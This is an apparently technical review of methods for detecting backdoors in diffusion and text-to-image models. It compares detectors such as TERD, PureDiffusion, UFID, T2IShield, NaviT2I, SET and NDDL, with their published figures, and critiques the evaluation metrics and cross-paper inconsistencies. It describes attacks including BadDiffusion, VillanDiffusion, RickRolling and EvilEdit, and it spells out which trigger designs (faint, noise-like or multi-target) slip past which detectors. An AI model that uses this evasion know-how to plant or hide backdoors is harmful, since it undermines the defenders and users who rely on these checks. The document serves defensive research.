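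Jiang and colleagues tested Diff-Cleanse on 177 clean and 196 backdoored models. Its accuracy was 97% for VillanDiffusion models that use ODE samplers on CIFAR-10 and 100% in every other group. In some groups, the target was a class of images, such as horses or handwritten sevens. For these, they lowered the similarity threshold from 0.9 to 0.75, since two images of horses are less alike than two copies of one picture. A defender doesn't know the type of target in advance and would have to choose one threshold or try both. A clean model's images are more likely to count as similar at the lower threshold, so the relevant FPR is the one at 0.75 or with both thresholds in use.

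The detector also checks its score after every step of the trigger search, for up to 100 steps, and stops as soon as the score reaches 0.5. Any of these checks can produce a false alarm on a clean model. To compute an AUROC, an evaluator would have to run the full search on every model and record the highest score, because stopping early makes the recorded score depend on the threshold.

Jiang and colleagues found that Elijah's accuracy was 100% for BadDiffusion and for TrojDiff with a single target picture, but 62% for VillanDiffusion with ODE samplers on CIFAR-10 and 50% for VillanDiffusion's latent diffusion models.

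### Flagging a model if either test fires

Image tests struggle with varied targets and trigger tests with faint triggers, so it makes sense to combine them. *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (Truong and Le, 2025) does this in a system called PureDiffusion, which flags a model if either test is positive. The image test measures the mean distance between images within two sets, one generated with the candidate trigger and one without it. It is positive if the mean distance in the triggered set is at most a fifth of that in the other set. The trigger test again uses the KL divergence, with a threshold set on clean models.

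Two tests can be combined by flagging a model if either test flags it. This catches more backdoors than one test alone but also raises more false alarms. If the tests are independent and each has a false positive rate (FPR) of 5%, a clean model passes both with probability 0.95² = 90.25%, so the combined FPR is 9.75%. To keep the combined FPR at 5%, each test would need an FPR of about 2.5%. If the tests tend to flag the same clean models, the combined FPR is lower, but never lower than the larger of the two individual FPRs.

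Truong and Le evaluated the system on 100 clean and 200 backdoored models, mostly for CIFAR-10. They used the attacks' default triggers, such as a gray box or a small stop sign, and harder ones, such as a warning sign or a large stop sign. The table shows their results converted to TPR and FPR.

| Attack and triggers | Elijah: TPR / FPR | TERD: TPR / FPR | PureDiffusion: TPR / FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
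| BadDiffusion, default | 89.1% / 53.2% | 96.2% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| BadDiffusion, difficult | 25.0% / 49.9% | 11.7% / 0% | 92.6% / 0% |
| TrojDiff, default | 43.2% / 12.8% | 92.5% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| TrojDiff, difficult | 15.9% / 17.2% | 65.5% / 0% | 98.3% / 0% |
| VillanDiffusion, default | 11.5% / 39.9% | 88.9% / 3.9% | 100% / 0% |
| VillanDiffusion, difficult | 8.2% / 31.6% | 5.8% / 13.8% | 76.2% / 4.3% |

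TERD's TPR for BadDiffusion fell from 96.2% to 11.7% when the triggers changed but the attack stayed the same. Truong and Le attribute the drop to trigger inversion, which failed on many of the harder patterns and so left the detector little to detect. TERD's perfect scores in its own evaluation are therefore weak evidence of how well it detects backdoors with different kinds of triggers. On the harder VillanDiffusion triggers, both older detectors flagged clean models more often than backdoored ones.

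Truong and Le also measured the two tests separately on attacks designed to defeat one of them. When the backdoor had three target pictures, the image test caught 52.5% of the models and the trigger test 97.1%. When the attacker constrained the trigger to resemble Gaussian noise, the image test caught 96.5% and the trigger test only 23.7%. Together, the two tests caught at least 97% in both cases.

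The false alarm rates in this experiment are harder to believe. On the models with three targets, the image test had an FPR of 6.8% and the trigger test 1.2%, yet the reported rate for the combination is 1.1%. For the attack with noise-like triggers, the separate rates are 1.8% and 7.1%, and the combined rate is 0.8%. The combined rule flags a model if either test does, so on the same models and with the same thresholds, its FPRs must be at least 6.8% and 7.1%. The figures must come from different models, runs or thresholds, or contain an error, so the combined rule's false alarm rate is uncertain.

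### What one threshold leaves unknown

None of these four evaluations uses AUROC for model-level detection. An et al. and Jiang et al. report accuracy, while the TERD and PureDiffusion evaluations report the shares of clean and backdoored models classified correctly. These results determine AUROC only when the detector makes no errors, in which case its AUROC on that sample is 1. For the harder VillanDiffusion triggers, PureDiffusion had a TPR of 76.2% at an FPR of 4.3%, which is consistent with an AUROC anywhere from 0.73 to 0.99.

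The AUROC would help show why a detector fails. If it is high, the scores separate the models well, and a better threshold might fix the detector. A low AUROC would suggest a problem with the features or with trigger inversion. Elijah's poor results in the later papers could have either cause, and its accuracy doesn't show which. An either-test rule has no single score for ranking models, but an evaluator could report an AUROC for each test and the TPR and FPR of the combination. Publishing each model's features would be even better, because readers could compute any of these measures themselves.

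### Several targets, patches, objects and styles

Image tests weaken when the target isn't one fixed picture. Suppose a trigger produces one of m pictures, each equally often. Two generated images show the same picture with probability 1/m, so if different target pictures are as far apart as ordinary images, the mean distance between generated images falls only to 1 − 1/m of its usual value. That is a half with two targets and two thirds with three, whereas PureDiffusion's image test requires a fall to one fifth. The test still caught about half of the models with three targets, perhaps because the recovered trigger often produced one of them more than the others. Diff-Cleanse would have a similar problem with three targets, since its largest group would contain about a third of the images and its threshold is a half.

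A patch that covers 10% of the image lowers the mean pixel distance by about 10% if the rest varies as usual. A fivefold drop would require a patch that covers 80% of the image. Total variation doesn't help much either, because a normal picture with a small patch is about as smooth as one without.

When the target is an object, pixel distance may hardly change, because photographs of cats in different poses, places and colors are about as far apart in pixels as any other photographs. A content measure such as CLIP similarity can detect that they all show cats, but it needs a looser threshold. Jiang and colleagues, for example, lowered theirs from 0.9 to 0.75. When the target is an added style, the content can still vary, so the outputs might not form a group of similar images at all.

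These last cases matter mostly for text-to-image models, where even a clean model generates related images from a single prompt. For example, twenty images generated from "a dog in a park" will all show dogs in parks. A useful test compares images made with and without the suspected trigger, over many prompts, using a measure that can recognize the kind of change the attacker made. Testing the recovered trigger itself doesn't require knowing what the target looks like, but TERD's version of this test requires the trigger to be a shift in the noise.

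### Text-to-image models

Model-level tests for triggers in prompts are much less developed. *TokenScanner* (2026) presents one for LoRAs, small, widely shared files of added weights that teach a text-to-image model a new subject or style. According to the paper, Elijah, TERD and Diff-Cleanse mainly target triggers in the noise and don't directly apply to triggers in text, where any token in the vocabulary might be one. TokenScanner therefore scans the full vocabulary, which can detect a backdoored LoRA and identify its trigger.

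Most detectors for text-to-image models classify single prompts instead. *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (2026), for example, assumes that the defender has already adopted a suspicious model and decides whether each incoming input is benign. Such a detector can protect a running service, but it can't show that a model is clean before deployment. *TokenScanner* points out that the detector has nothing to detect if no prompt contains the trigger.

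Whether false positives are counted per token or per model matters especially when a detector scans the whole vocabulary. The early versions of Stable Diffusion have a vocabulary of about 49,000 tokens. If a scan wrongly flagged 1 harmless token in 10,000, it would raise about five false alarms per clean model, and more than 99% of clean models would have at least one if the errors were independent. Keeping the FPR for whole models at 5% would require an error rate of about one in a million tokens. An evaluation of such a scan should therefore count clean models with any false alarm, because a detector with a low error rate per token can still reject almost every clean model.

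Triggers of several words are even harder to find. There are about 2.4 billion ordered pairs of tokens, too many to test one at a time, and a scan of single tokens might miss a phrase whose individual tokens don't activate the backdoor.

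## Testing whether a single input carries a trigger

An input-level detector checks whether the model processes an input differently from clean ones. It doesn't have to search for a trigger, because a triggered input already contains it. Researchers have looked for that difference in the starting noise, the finished images, the attention maps, the neuron activations and the course of the denoising process. The choice matters because a signal that is obvious when the backdoor's target is one fixed picture can vanish when the target is a single object.

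### Triggers in the noise

Noise triggers are the easy case. TERD's input test uses the recovered trigger r to tell clean noise, drawn from N(0, I), from triggered noise, drawn from N(r, γ²I). The textbook way to assign one sample x to either of two known distributions is to ask which makes it more probable. With γ = 1, x is more likely to be triggered if

x · r > ‖r‖²/2

where x · r multiplies the matching values of the sample and the trigger and adds up the products. If the recovered trigger is exact, x · r averages 0 on clean noise and ‖r‖² on triggered noise, with a standard deviation of ‖r‖ in both cases. The two groups are therefore ‖r‖ standard deviations apart.

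That gap is wide for a visible trigger. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and a trigger that shifts a tenth of them by 0.5 has a norm of about 8.8. A threshold halfway between the groups would misclassify about 6 samples in a million. The same shift is hard to detect without knowing the trigger. A test that measured only the overall size of the noise, ‖x‖², would have an AUROC of about 0.75.

Lin and colleagues reran TERD's input test on BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion, with a gray box or a Hello Kitty picture as the trigger, and it classified 100% of both clean and triggered samples correctly. This is the result expected from the arithmetic for any visible trigger at full strength, as long as the inversion roughly works. If the recovered trigger had a cosine similarity of only 0.5 with the true one, the gap between clean and triggered samples would shrink from 8.8 to 4.4 standard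 deviations, but the best threshold would still misclassify only 1.4% of samples.

A perfect score on this test therefore shows that the inversion found roughly the right direction, but not how accurate the recovered trigger is or which of two working detectors is better. The result also doesn't extend to faint triggers, since even a detector that knows the trigger exactly has an error rate of 16% when the trigger's norm is 2. The benchmark includes InviBackdoor, an attack that optimizes its trigger to be imperceptible, but the TERD rerun covers only the other three noise attacks. A more informative test would weaken the trigger step by step until errors appear. It could also measure a very low FPR, since clean noise is easy to generate in bulk. A service that draws its own starting noise never receives a triggered sample, so the test matters only where users can supply the noise.

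### Comparing images from altered inputs

Guan, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *UFID*, designed a detector for defenders who can only submit inputs and look at the images. It makes several altered copies of an input. For a noise sample, it adds a little fresh Gaussian noise, with a weight such as 0.01. For a prompt, it appends a random phrase, such as "Iron Man" or "Kitchen Dish Washer". The model generates an image from each version, and an encoder such as CLIP turns each image into a vector v. With m altered copies, the score is

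score = Σ cos(vⱼ, vₖ) / (m(m − 1)), summed over all pairs j < k

The score is proportional to the average similarity of two images. Adding "Iron Man" to the end of a clean prompt should produce a rather different picture, whereas a triggered prompt should still produce the target. The detector flags inputs that score above a threshold set on a small clean sample. Four altered copies of each input were enough for stable results.

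Guan and colleagues argue that even a small perturbation to trigger-free input noise substantially changes the generated image. They ran these tests on DDPMs, whose standard sampler adds fresh noise at every step, so the images might have varied even without the perturbation. A deterministic sampler would probably turn nearly identical noise samples into nearly identical images, with or without a trigger, so the results may not carry over to such samplers.

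On CIFAR-10 and on celebrity faces, UFID had AUROCs between 0.96 and 1.00 against BadDiffusion and three versions of TrojDiff. TERD, which needs the model's weights, scored 1.00 in every case. A detector can still make errors when its AUROC rounds to 1.00. For TrojDiff with a single target picture on CIFAR-10, UFID's precision was 0.95 and its recall 0.94. It therefore missed 6% of the triggered samples and, if the test contained equal numbers of clean and triggered samples, flagged about 5% of the clean ones.

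Prompt triggers were harder to detect. On Stable Diffusion v1.4, with captions of either portraits or Pokémon, UFID's AUROC was 0.94 to 0.96 for VillanDiffusion and 0.87 to 0.91 for RickRolling. The weakest result, 0.81 to 0.82, was for the personalization attack by Huang and colleagues. On the portrait data, UFID missed 28% of that attack's triggered prompts and, again assuming a balanced test, flagged about 23% of clean ones. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the method weakens when an attack's target images vary as much as clean ones, as BadT2I's do.

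### Attention maps that grow alike

A detector with access to the model's internals can examine how the prompt affects the image. A cross-attention layer's weights for one token form a map of where in the image that token has influence. In a normal image of a dog on a beach, the map for "dog" is strongest on the dog and the map for "beach" is strongest on the sand.

T2IShield relies on a finding that its developers call assimilation: in triggered prompts, the maps of different tokens become similar. The detector averages each token's map over the denoising steps and measures how much the maps still differ. The simpler of its two versions, called FTT, uses the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. One can write the idea as

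F = average over tokens i of ‖M⁽ⁱ⁾ − M̄‖

where M⁽ⁱ⁾ is the map of token i and M̄ the average map. A low F is suspicious. The other version, CDA, looks for subtler changes in how the maps vary together. It computes their covariance matrix and classifies it by discriminant analysis, a method that normally learns from labeled examples of both classes.

Lin and colleagues plotted these maps for two attacks. VillanCond, their name for the prompt version of VillanDiffusion, generates one fixed picture of a cat when the prompt contains "latte coffee", and its maps looked much the same for every token. The maps stayed distinct for EvilEdit, which replaces a dog with a cat. Lin and colleagues suggest that such a precise target has little influence on the rest of the description.

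This explanation makes sense mechanically. When the target is a fixed picture, the other words no longer describe anything in the image, so "beach" and "dog" don't need to act on different regions. The beach, the sky and the ball still have to appear in their places if the target is only one object, so their tokens still need separate maps. The only difference is that the map for "dog" now outlines a cat, which measures of similarity between tokens can't detect. Lin and colleagues think a finer analysis could exploit this mismatch between word and object.

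*Scaling Exposes the Trigger* provides stronger evidence than a few plotted examples, because it reran several older detectors on Stable Diffusion v1.4 and reported their scores. Both versions of T2IShield, FTT and CDA, had an AUROC of 0.999 against RickRolling, which discards nearly all of the original prompt. Against EvilEdit, which keeps most of it, FTT scored 0.363 and CDA 0.450. Other results fit this pattern less well. FTT scored only 0.733 against VillanDiffusion, even though fixed pictures should be its best case. CDA scored 0.998 against BadT2I, which usually leaves most of the scene intact, so the attention maps evidently contain some traces of a backdoor even when they haven't become alike.

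CDA did worst against IBA, an attack on the text encoder that uses sentence structure as the trigger. CDA's AUROC was 0.055, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, because it ranked nearly all triggered prompts as less suspicious than clean ones. Reversing the score would give 0.945, but a defender who doesn't know the attack can't know when to reverse it.

### A word with too much influence

NaviT2I doesn't compare tokens' maps. It looks for a word whose masking changes the neuron activations unusually much at the start of generation. Some change is normal, because removing "dog" from a prompt also removes the dog. The detector therefore divides by the change in meaning:

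score of a word = change in activations / change in the prompt's meaning

Suppose the trigger is an invisible character. Masking it barely changes the prompt's meaning but changes the activations a lot, so its score is high. Masking "dog" changes both, so its score is moderate. The detector then measures how far the most unusual score in the prompt is from the others and compares that distance with a threshold fitted to clean prompts.

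This signal doesn't depend on the trigger dominating the image. In the reruns on Stable Diffusion v1.4, NaviT2I had AUROCs of 0.999 for RickRolling and BadT2I and 0.995 for VillanDiffusion. Its AUROCs were much lower when the trigger was ordinary language, at 0.708 for EvilEdit, whose trigger was "beautiful cat", and 0.549 for IBA. "Beautiful" and "cat" change the meaning as well as the activations, which lowers their scores. IBA's trigger is a sentence structure, which may remain in place when one word is masked, so no word stands out.

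Lin and colleagues compared the size of neuron activations for clean and triggered prompts in a model backdoored through DreamBooth, and found that the differences became clearer as generation went on. A detector that checks only the start of generation could miss such differences, though NaviT2I uses a different measure from theirs.

### Scaling the attention scores

*Scaling Exposes the Trigger* proposes a detector called SET, which disturbs the attention layers and measures how they respond. It multiplies the similarity scores S between image positions and tokens by a factor λ before the softmax function turns them into weights for averaging the values V:

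R(λ) = softmax(λS) V

shift(λ) = mean squared difference between R(λ) and R(1)

A factor λ below 1 spreads attention more evenly over the tokens, while a factor above 1 concentrates it on the highest-scoring one. For example, suppose one position attends to two tokens with scores 2 and 0 and values 1 and 0. The normal output is 0.88. It falls to 0.60 at λ = 0.2 and rises to 1.00 at λ = 7, so the squared shifts are 0.080 and 0.014. If a trigger raises the first score from 2 to 6, the normal output becomes 0.998 and the squared shifts become 0.052 and less than 0.00001. Raising λ then hardly changes the output, because the first token already has almost all of the attention.

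A trigger could also make the shifts larger, and the paper's theorem doesn't determine the direction of the change. According to the theorem, the average shift near λ = 1 grows in proportion to (λ − 1)², at a rate that may differ between clean and triggered prompts. The curves differ if these rates differ, which the theorem assumes rather than proves. SET also uses the factors 0.2, 0.3, 7, 10 and 20, which are far from 1. The paper acknowledges that the approximation may not hold there, so the theorem motivates the method but doesn't guarantee that it works.

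Because the direction of the shift is unknown, SET learns what clean prompts look like and flags departures in either direction. It combines the shifts across five factors, the first five denoising steps and selected layers into one vector per prompt. It then trains a small network on 1,000 clean prompts to map each vector to a point z near a center c. A prompt's score is ‖z − c‖². Training also sets a radius around c, and SET flags prompts whose points fall outside it.

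For each attack, the evaluation used 1,000 captions of everyday photographs from the MS-COCO dataset, half of them containing triggers. SET's AUROC was at least 0.996 against RickRolling, VillanDiffusion and BadT2I, 0.929 against IBA and 0.834 against EvilEdit. SET averaged 0.951, and the next best detector, DAA-S, which follows how attention changes during denoising, averaged 0.860.

Against IBA, SET's scores ranked the prompts well, with an AUROC of 0.929, but its accuracy was only 64.9%. If the scores for clean and triggered prompts were Gaussian with equal spread, that AUROC would allow an accuracy of about 85% at the best threshold. The learned radius that SET uses as its threshold was therefore probably in the wrong place for this attack, and a user who relied on it would have gained little. If it let through 95% of clean prompts, it caught just 35% of triggered ones.

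The paper's ablation raises a larger doubt. Its baseline has the same AUROC and accuracy as the average over the five attacks, and each variant changes one setting.

| Setting | AUROC with other values | AUROC with the chosen value |
|---|---|---|
| Clean training prompts | 0.378 (600), 0.618 (800), 0.445 (1,200), 0.701 (1,500) | 0.951 (1,000) |
| Denoising steps | 0.143 (1), 0.420 (3), 0.683 (7), 0.308 (9) | 0.951 (first 5) |
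| Layers | 0.560 (up only), 0.579 (down only), 0.647 (all) | 0.951 (up and down) |
| Scaling of self-attention as well | 0.338 (no) | 0.951 (yes) |

The paper explains that too few clean prompts describe normal behavior poorly and too many make the normal region too large. That could produce a gradual rise and fall, but not a drop from 0.951 to 0.445 after adding 200 prompts, then a rise to 0.701 after adding 300 more. Either the training is unstable or the chosen settings happen to suit these attacks. A defender without triggered prompts has no way to find such a narrow optimum, so the average of 0.951 probably overstates how well SET would do against an unfamiliar attack.

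### Predicting the next denoising step

*Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents NDDL, a detector that also learns only from clean prompts but models the whole course of generation. At each step t, NDDL summarizes the model's state in a vector rₜ, which combines four measures each of the cross-attention weights, the latent picture and the predicted noise. These measures include how concentrated the attention is, how much the latent changed since the last step and how the latent's energy divides between coarse and fine detail.

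A network G then learns to predict the change from one step to the next. For a new prompt, the detector compares its prediction with what happens:

error at step t = ‖rₜ₊₁ − (rₜ + G(rₜ, t))‖² / d

where d is the length of the vector. It averages the errors over short windows of steps and takes the highest average as the score, so that a brief disturbance doesn't disappear in the average over the whole run. The threshold is the mean score of separate clean prompts plus a chosen number of standard deviations.

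Suppose the prediction for normal behavior is never off by more than η, and the trigger shifts the next state by δ. A clean prompt then has a prediction error of at most η, and a triggered one has an error of at least δ − η. If δ is more than twice η, these ranges don't overlap, and the error distinguishes triggered prompts from clean ones. A better predictor can therefore detect smaller disturbances, but this argument doesn't establish how large a disturbance a real backdoor causes.

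For each attack, Li and colleagues sampled 1,000 benign and 1,000 triggered prompts from DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts written by Stable Diffusion users. The table shows the reported AUROCs. MasqLoRA hides a backdoor in a LoRA, and STEBA plants backdoors with less computation.

| Attack and trigger | Stable Diffusion v1.5 | Stable Diffusion XL |
|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, invisible character or "I like this photo." | 0.992 | 0.990 |
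| EvilEdit, "beautiful cat" | 0.986 | 0.987 |
| MasqLoRA, "cool car" | 0.983 | 0.982 |
| RickRolling, Cyrillic o | 0.981 | 0.971 |
| STEBA, "A Object:" | 0.970 | 0.970 |

NDDL did worst on STEBA, but the competing detectors did even worse on it. The best of them, STEDF, scored 0.896 on v1.5 and 0.831 on XL. Li and colleagues also tested NDDL on two models that use a transformer instead of a U-Net. Its AUROC was 0.927 on Stable Diffusion v3.5, against RickRolling, and 0.917 on PixArt-α. Both are lower than its results on U-Nets, and the v3.5 result covers only one attack, so it is little evidence of how well NDDL would detect others on that model.

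An ablation on BadT2I suggests that detection depends mostly on combining signals. Attention, latent or noise measures alone gave AUROCs of about 0.6. Attention and latent measures together reached 0.888, and all three reached 0.992. The middle third of the denoising steps was the most useful and the first third the least. This is compatible with SET and NaviT2I using the first steps, because they measure how the network responds to a deliberate change, while NDDL measures whether an undisturbed run is predictable.

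### The same detector in different papers

Three of these papers ran UFID, and two ran T2IShield and NaviT2I on some of the same attacks, but the results often disagree. The table gives AUROCs. A range in the column for Guan and colleagues covers their two datasets and, for RickRolling, both versions of the attack. Where *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* has two values for T2IShield, they are for FTT and CDA.

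| Detector and attack | Guan and colleagues, v1.4 | *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, v1.4 | Li and colleagues, v1.5 | Li and colleagues, XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UFID, VillanDiffusion | 0.94–0.96 | 0.999 | – | – |
| UFID, RickRolling | 0.87–0.91 | 0.374 | 0.617 | 0.565 |
| UFID, BadT2I | – | 0.287 | 0.714 | 0.657 |
| UFID, EvilEdit | – | 0.490 | 0.622 | 0.670 |
| T2IShield, RickRolling | – | 0.999 / 0.999 | 0.861 | 0.818 |
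| T2IShield, BadT2I | – | 0.723 / 0.998 | 0.846 | 0.849 |
| T2IShield, EvilEdit | – | 0.363 / 0.450 | 0.858 | 0.845 |
| NaviT2I, RickRolling | – | 0.999 | 0.891 | 0.849 |
| NaviT2I, BadT2I | – | 0.999 | 0.969 | 0.929 |
| NaviT2I, EvilEdit | – | 0.708 | 0.955 | 0.964 |

Part of the disagreement may come from how the AUROC was calculated. In Li and colleagues' results for v1.5 and XL, the AUROC is always within two points of the accuracy, which is unusual. A detector with Gaussian scores and an accuracy of 85.5% at its best threshold would have an AUROC of about 0.93. But an AUROC computed from yes-or-no verdicts instead of scores is the average of the TPR and the share of clean prompts that pass, which equals the accuracy on a balanced test.

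The RickRolling results support this reading. NaviT2I's accuracy was 88.2% in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* and 88.0% on v1.5 in Li and colleagues' test, but its AUROC was 0.999 in the first and 0.891 in the second. T2IShield's accuracy was 85.7% with FTT in the first and 85.5% in the second, with AUROCs of 0.999 and 0.861. Each detector may well have performed about equally in both tests. If so, the lower AUROCs reflect the detectors' thresholds and understate how well their scores rank the prompts. The same would apply to NDDL's AUROCs.

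The difference in results on EvilEdit is harder to explain. T2IShield and NaviT2I both had much higher accuracy and AUROC in Li and colleagues' test. NaviT2I's accuracy, for example, was 94.8% there and 61.2% in the other paper. Both papers used "beautiful cat" as the trigger, and versions 1.4 and 1.5 of Stable Diffusion have the same architecture. But the prompts differed. MS-COCO captions are short, plain descriptions, while DiffusionDB prompts are often long lists of subjects, artists and styles. An inserted "beautiful cat" might stand out more in such a list, but confirming this would require testing both kinds of prompt on the same backdoored model.

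UFID's results are consistent across papers only for VillanDiffusion, the attack that suits it best because its target is a fixed picture. In the later paper's rerun, UFID's AUROC of 0.374 against RickRolling means that triggered prompts tended to give more varied images than clean ones, the opposite of what Guan and colleagues found. Guan and colleagues used portraits and Pokémon while the later paper used everyday scenes, but this difference is unlikely to explain the reversal. UFID's accuracy in the rerun was 50.1%, so its threshold failed as well. The cause may be the version of the attack, the implementation or the prompts, but in any case UFID's AUROC in one paper is a poor guide to what another would measure.

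Guan and colleagues' comparison with T2IShield is flawed because the two detectors were not tested on the same prompts. T2IShield's code was unavailable, so they copied its precision and recall from the original paper.

### Clean prompts that look triggered

NDDL's accuracy against BadT2I was 99.0%, or 20 errors in 2,000 prompts. If half of those errors were false alarms, its false positive rate was 1%. At that rate, if 1 prompt in 1,000 carried a trigger, about 91% of its alarms would be false. The published totals don't show which clean prompts caused false alarms, but the way each score works suggests likely candidates.

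UFID should have trouble with clean prompts whose images hardly change when the prompt gets longer, such as a request for a famous painting. Very long prompts should also cause trouble, because the early versions of Stable Diffusion process only 77 tokens, so a phrase added beyond that limit has no effect. The images from all the copies then differ only because of the starting noise. T2IShield might flag clean prompts for a single subject that fills the picture, such as "a close-up of sand", because several words act on the same area.

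NaviT2I treats a word as risky if it has a large effect on the picture but a small effect on the measured meaning. Personalized models contain such words by design. For example, someone who has used DreamBooth to teach a model what their dog looks like may use a rare, meaningless token to generate pictures of the dog. To a detector, this token is very similar to a trigger, and the personalization attack by Huang and colleagues uses the same mechanism. A test without personalized models can't show how often a detector would flag these harmless tokens.

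SET and NDDL flag inputs that differ from their clean reference prompts. A detector trained on captions may therefore flag long lists of style terms, prompts in other languages or single-word prompts, even on a clean model. Its FPR in deployment then depends on who uses the service, and a threshold fitted to one group of users could be wrong for another.

The choice of clean prompts can also make a test too easy. For EvilEdit, *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* compared 500 random captions with 500 captions in which "cat" was replaced with "beautiful cat". Nearly all the triggered prompts were about cats and most of the clean ones were not, so a detector could have scored well by flagging any prompt about cats. A fairer set of clean prompts would include the original cat captions and near misses such as "lovely cat" and "beautiful dog".

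An evaluator can also run the triggered prompts through a copy of the model from before the attack. That copy has no backdoor, so any alarm must come from the wording. If a detector flags "beautiful cat" equally often on both models, it has learned to recognize the phrase, and its AUROC on the backdoored model does not measure whether it can detect the backdoor.

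## How close a recovered trigger is to the true one

Defenders in the field don't know the true trigger, so all the distances below between recovered and true triggers come from laboratory tests in which researchers planted the backdoor themselves. For noise triggers, how close the recovered trigger comes depends on the loss that the search minimizes. Elijah, PureDiffusion and TERD use different losses, and each makes its own assumption about the attack.

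### What each search looks for

BadDiffusion mixes a little of its trigger r into the picture at every noising step:

x′ₜ = ρₜ x′ₜ₋₁ + (1 − ρₜ) r + √(1 − ρₜ²) ε

where ρₜ = aₜ/aₜ₋₁ is slightly below 1. During generation, the sampler has to take that amount of r out again. It can do so only through the network's prediction, which it multiplies by (1 − ρₜ²)/√(1 − aₜ²) before subtracting it (both amounts also carry a factor 1/ρₜ, which cancels). By matching the two amounts, Truong and Le (2024), in *PureDiffusion*, found that the prediction must contain λₜ r, where

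λₜ = (1 − ρₜ) √(1 − aₜ²) / (1 − ρₜ²) = √(1 − aₜ²) / (1 + ρₜ)

At the first denoising step of a standard DDPM, aₜ is about 0.006 and ρₜ is 0.990, so λₜ is 0.50.

Elijah's loss uses only this first step. It measures the gap between λτ and the average prediction for noise containing the candidate trigger τ. An all-zero τ also makes the loss nearly zero, because predictions on clean noise average about zero. The loss does not rule out this solution, although the search starts from random values between 0 and 1.

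An and colleagues chose λ empirically, testing values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 on some of their models and keeping 0.5 because it gave the best detection. Mo and colleagues criticize this value as a compromise between 1, which they give for BadDiffusion, and 0, which they give for TrojDiff. But their own formula for BadDiffusion, the one above, gives 0.50 at the first step, so Elijah's value is almost exactly right for that attack.

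The papers also disagree about TrojDiff. In Mo and colleagues' formulation, the attacker trains the network to predict only the noise, so its output contains no trigger term. Truong and Le (2025) derive a term that is about half of the shift at the first step. If Mo and colleagues are right, Elijah's loss isn't zero at the true trigger and biases the search toward smaller patterns.

PureDiffusion applies the same idea to several steps. It starts the sampler from ε + τ, lets it run to a randomly chosen step t, and adjusts τ to reduce

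average of ‖M(xₜ, t) − λₜτ‖²

where M is the network and xₜ is the picture that the sampler has reached. The 2024 version used the first 10 denoising steps. For BadDiffusion, λₜ stays at about 0.50 over those steps, so the gain over Elijah can't come from a better value of λ. It presumably comes from requiring one pattern to satisfy several equations at once.

A defender who knows the noise schedule and the type of attack can calculate λₜ. Otherwise, PureDiffusion estimates it by planting a second backdoor, with a known trigger s, in a copy of the suspicious model. It then measures how much of s appears in the predictions:

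λₜ = M(xₜ, t) · s / ‖s‖²

This works if λₜ doesn't depend on the trigger or target, and Truong and Le found only small differences between the trigger-target pairs they tried. The simulated attack must also use the real attack's trigger schedule, which the defender doesn't know. Truong and Le's 2025 paper recommends this estimate for defenders without access to the model's parameters, but fine-tuning a copy and running gradient descent through the network both require them.

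TERD avoids λ altogether. It gives the network two inputs with the same candidate trigger but different noise, ε₁ and ε₂, and subtracts the known noise from each prediction. If the trigger adds the same amount to both predictions, that amount cancels in the difference:

loss = ‖[M(x₁, t) − ε₁] − [M(x₂, t) − ε₂]‖ − w‖τ‖

The last term, with a chosen weight w, rewards larger patterns and so keeps the search from settling on all zeros.

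TERD would need the target image to build x₁ and x₂, but the defender doesn't have it. Its estimation stage therefore replaces the target with random noise and uses only steps close to T. Mo and colleagues prove that the divergence between the real and substitute inputs never grows as t increases. The proof doesn't establish how small the divergence becomes, but the target's weight at step T is only about 0.6%, so the substitution should do little harm. This stage also assumes that nearly the whole trigger is present at steps close to T.

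The refinement stage uses a fast sampler to generate an image from the estimated trigger, then improves the trigger using that image as the target. If the estimate is too poor to produce the true target, refinement uses the wrong image.

In their 2025 version of PureDiffusion, Truong and Le extended the search to the first 50 steps and added a second loss, much like TERD's, that compares predictions for two noise samples. The search minimizes the multi-step loss first, then the comparison loss.

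### Measuring the distance

For a recovered trigger τ and a true trigger r, each with d values, the usual measures are

L2 distance = ‖τ − r‖ = √Σ(τᵢ − rᵢ)²

mean squared error = ‖τ − r‖² / d

cosine similarity = τ · r / (‖τ‖ ‖r‖)

The L2 distance grows with image size, so the same error in every value gives four times the distance on a 128 × 128 image as on a 32 × 32 one. Mean squared error removes this effect. Cosine similarity compares the patterns regardless of their strength.

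Suppose the input has 3 color channels of 32 × 32 pixels, or 3,072 values, and the trigger is an 8 × 8 patch that raises every channel by 1. The trigger then has 192 values of 1 and zeros elsewhere, and its norm is √192 ≈ 13.9. The table compares six possible guesses at the trigger.

| Guess | L2 distance | Mean squared error | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right patch at half strength | 6.9 | 0.016 | 1 |
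| Right patch, one pixel to the side | 6.9 | 0.016 | 0.88 |
| All zeros | 13.9 | 0.063 | undefined |
| Right patch plus Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.3 | 16.6 | 0.090 | 0.64 |
| Right patch in a place that doesn't overlap | 19.6 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Random values between 0 and 1 | 32.0 | 0.333 | 0.22 |

The all-zero guess contains no information about the trigger and can't activate the backdoor, yet it is closer to the true trigger in L2 distance than the displaced patch, which has the right size, shape and strength. The displaced patch is wrong in 384 values, 192 at the true location and 192 at its own, while the all-zero guess is wrong only in the 192 at the true location. Mean squared error ranks the guesses in the same order because it is the squared distance divided by 3,072.

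Cosine similarity is correctly higher for the noisy patch than for the displaced one, but it needs a baseline too. Random values between 0 and 1 score 0.22 only because they and the patch are both positive on average. Dividing the L2 distance by ‖r‖ gives it a simple baseline. The empty guess then always scores 1, and a search that scores above 1 has done worse than that guess.

### The published distances

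In their comparison of the three detectors, Truong and Le also reported these average L2 distances.

| Attack and triggers | Elijah | TERD | PureDiffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion, default | 34.6 | 18.3 | 16.8 |
| BadDiffusion, difficult | 37.6 | 28.5 | 17.5 |
| TrojDiff, default | 24.8 | 4.9 | 6.0 |
| TrojDiff, difficult | 25.0 | 15.6 | 6.7 |
| VillanDiffusion, default | 39.6 | 27.5 | 25.5 |
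| VillanDiffusion, difficult | 31.6 | 26.8 | 17.7 |

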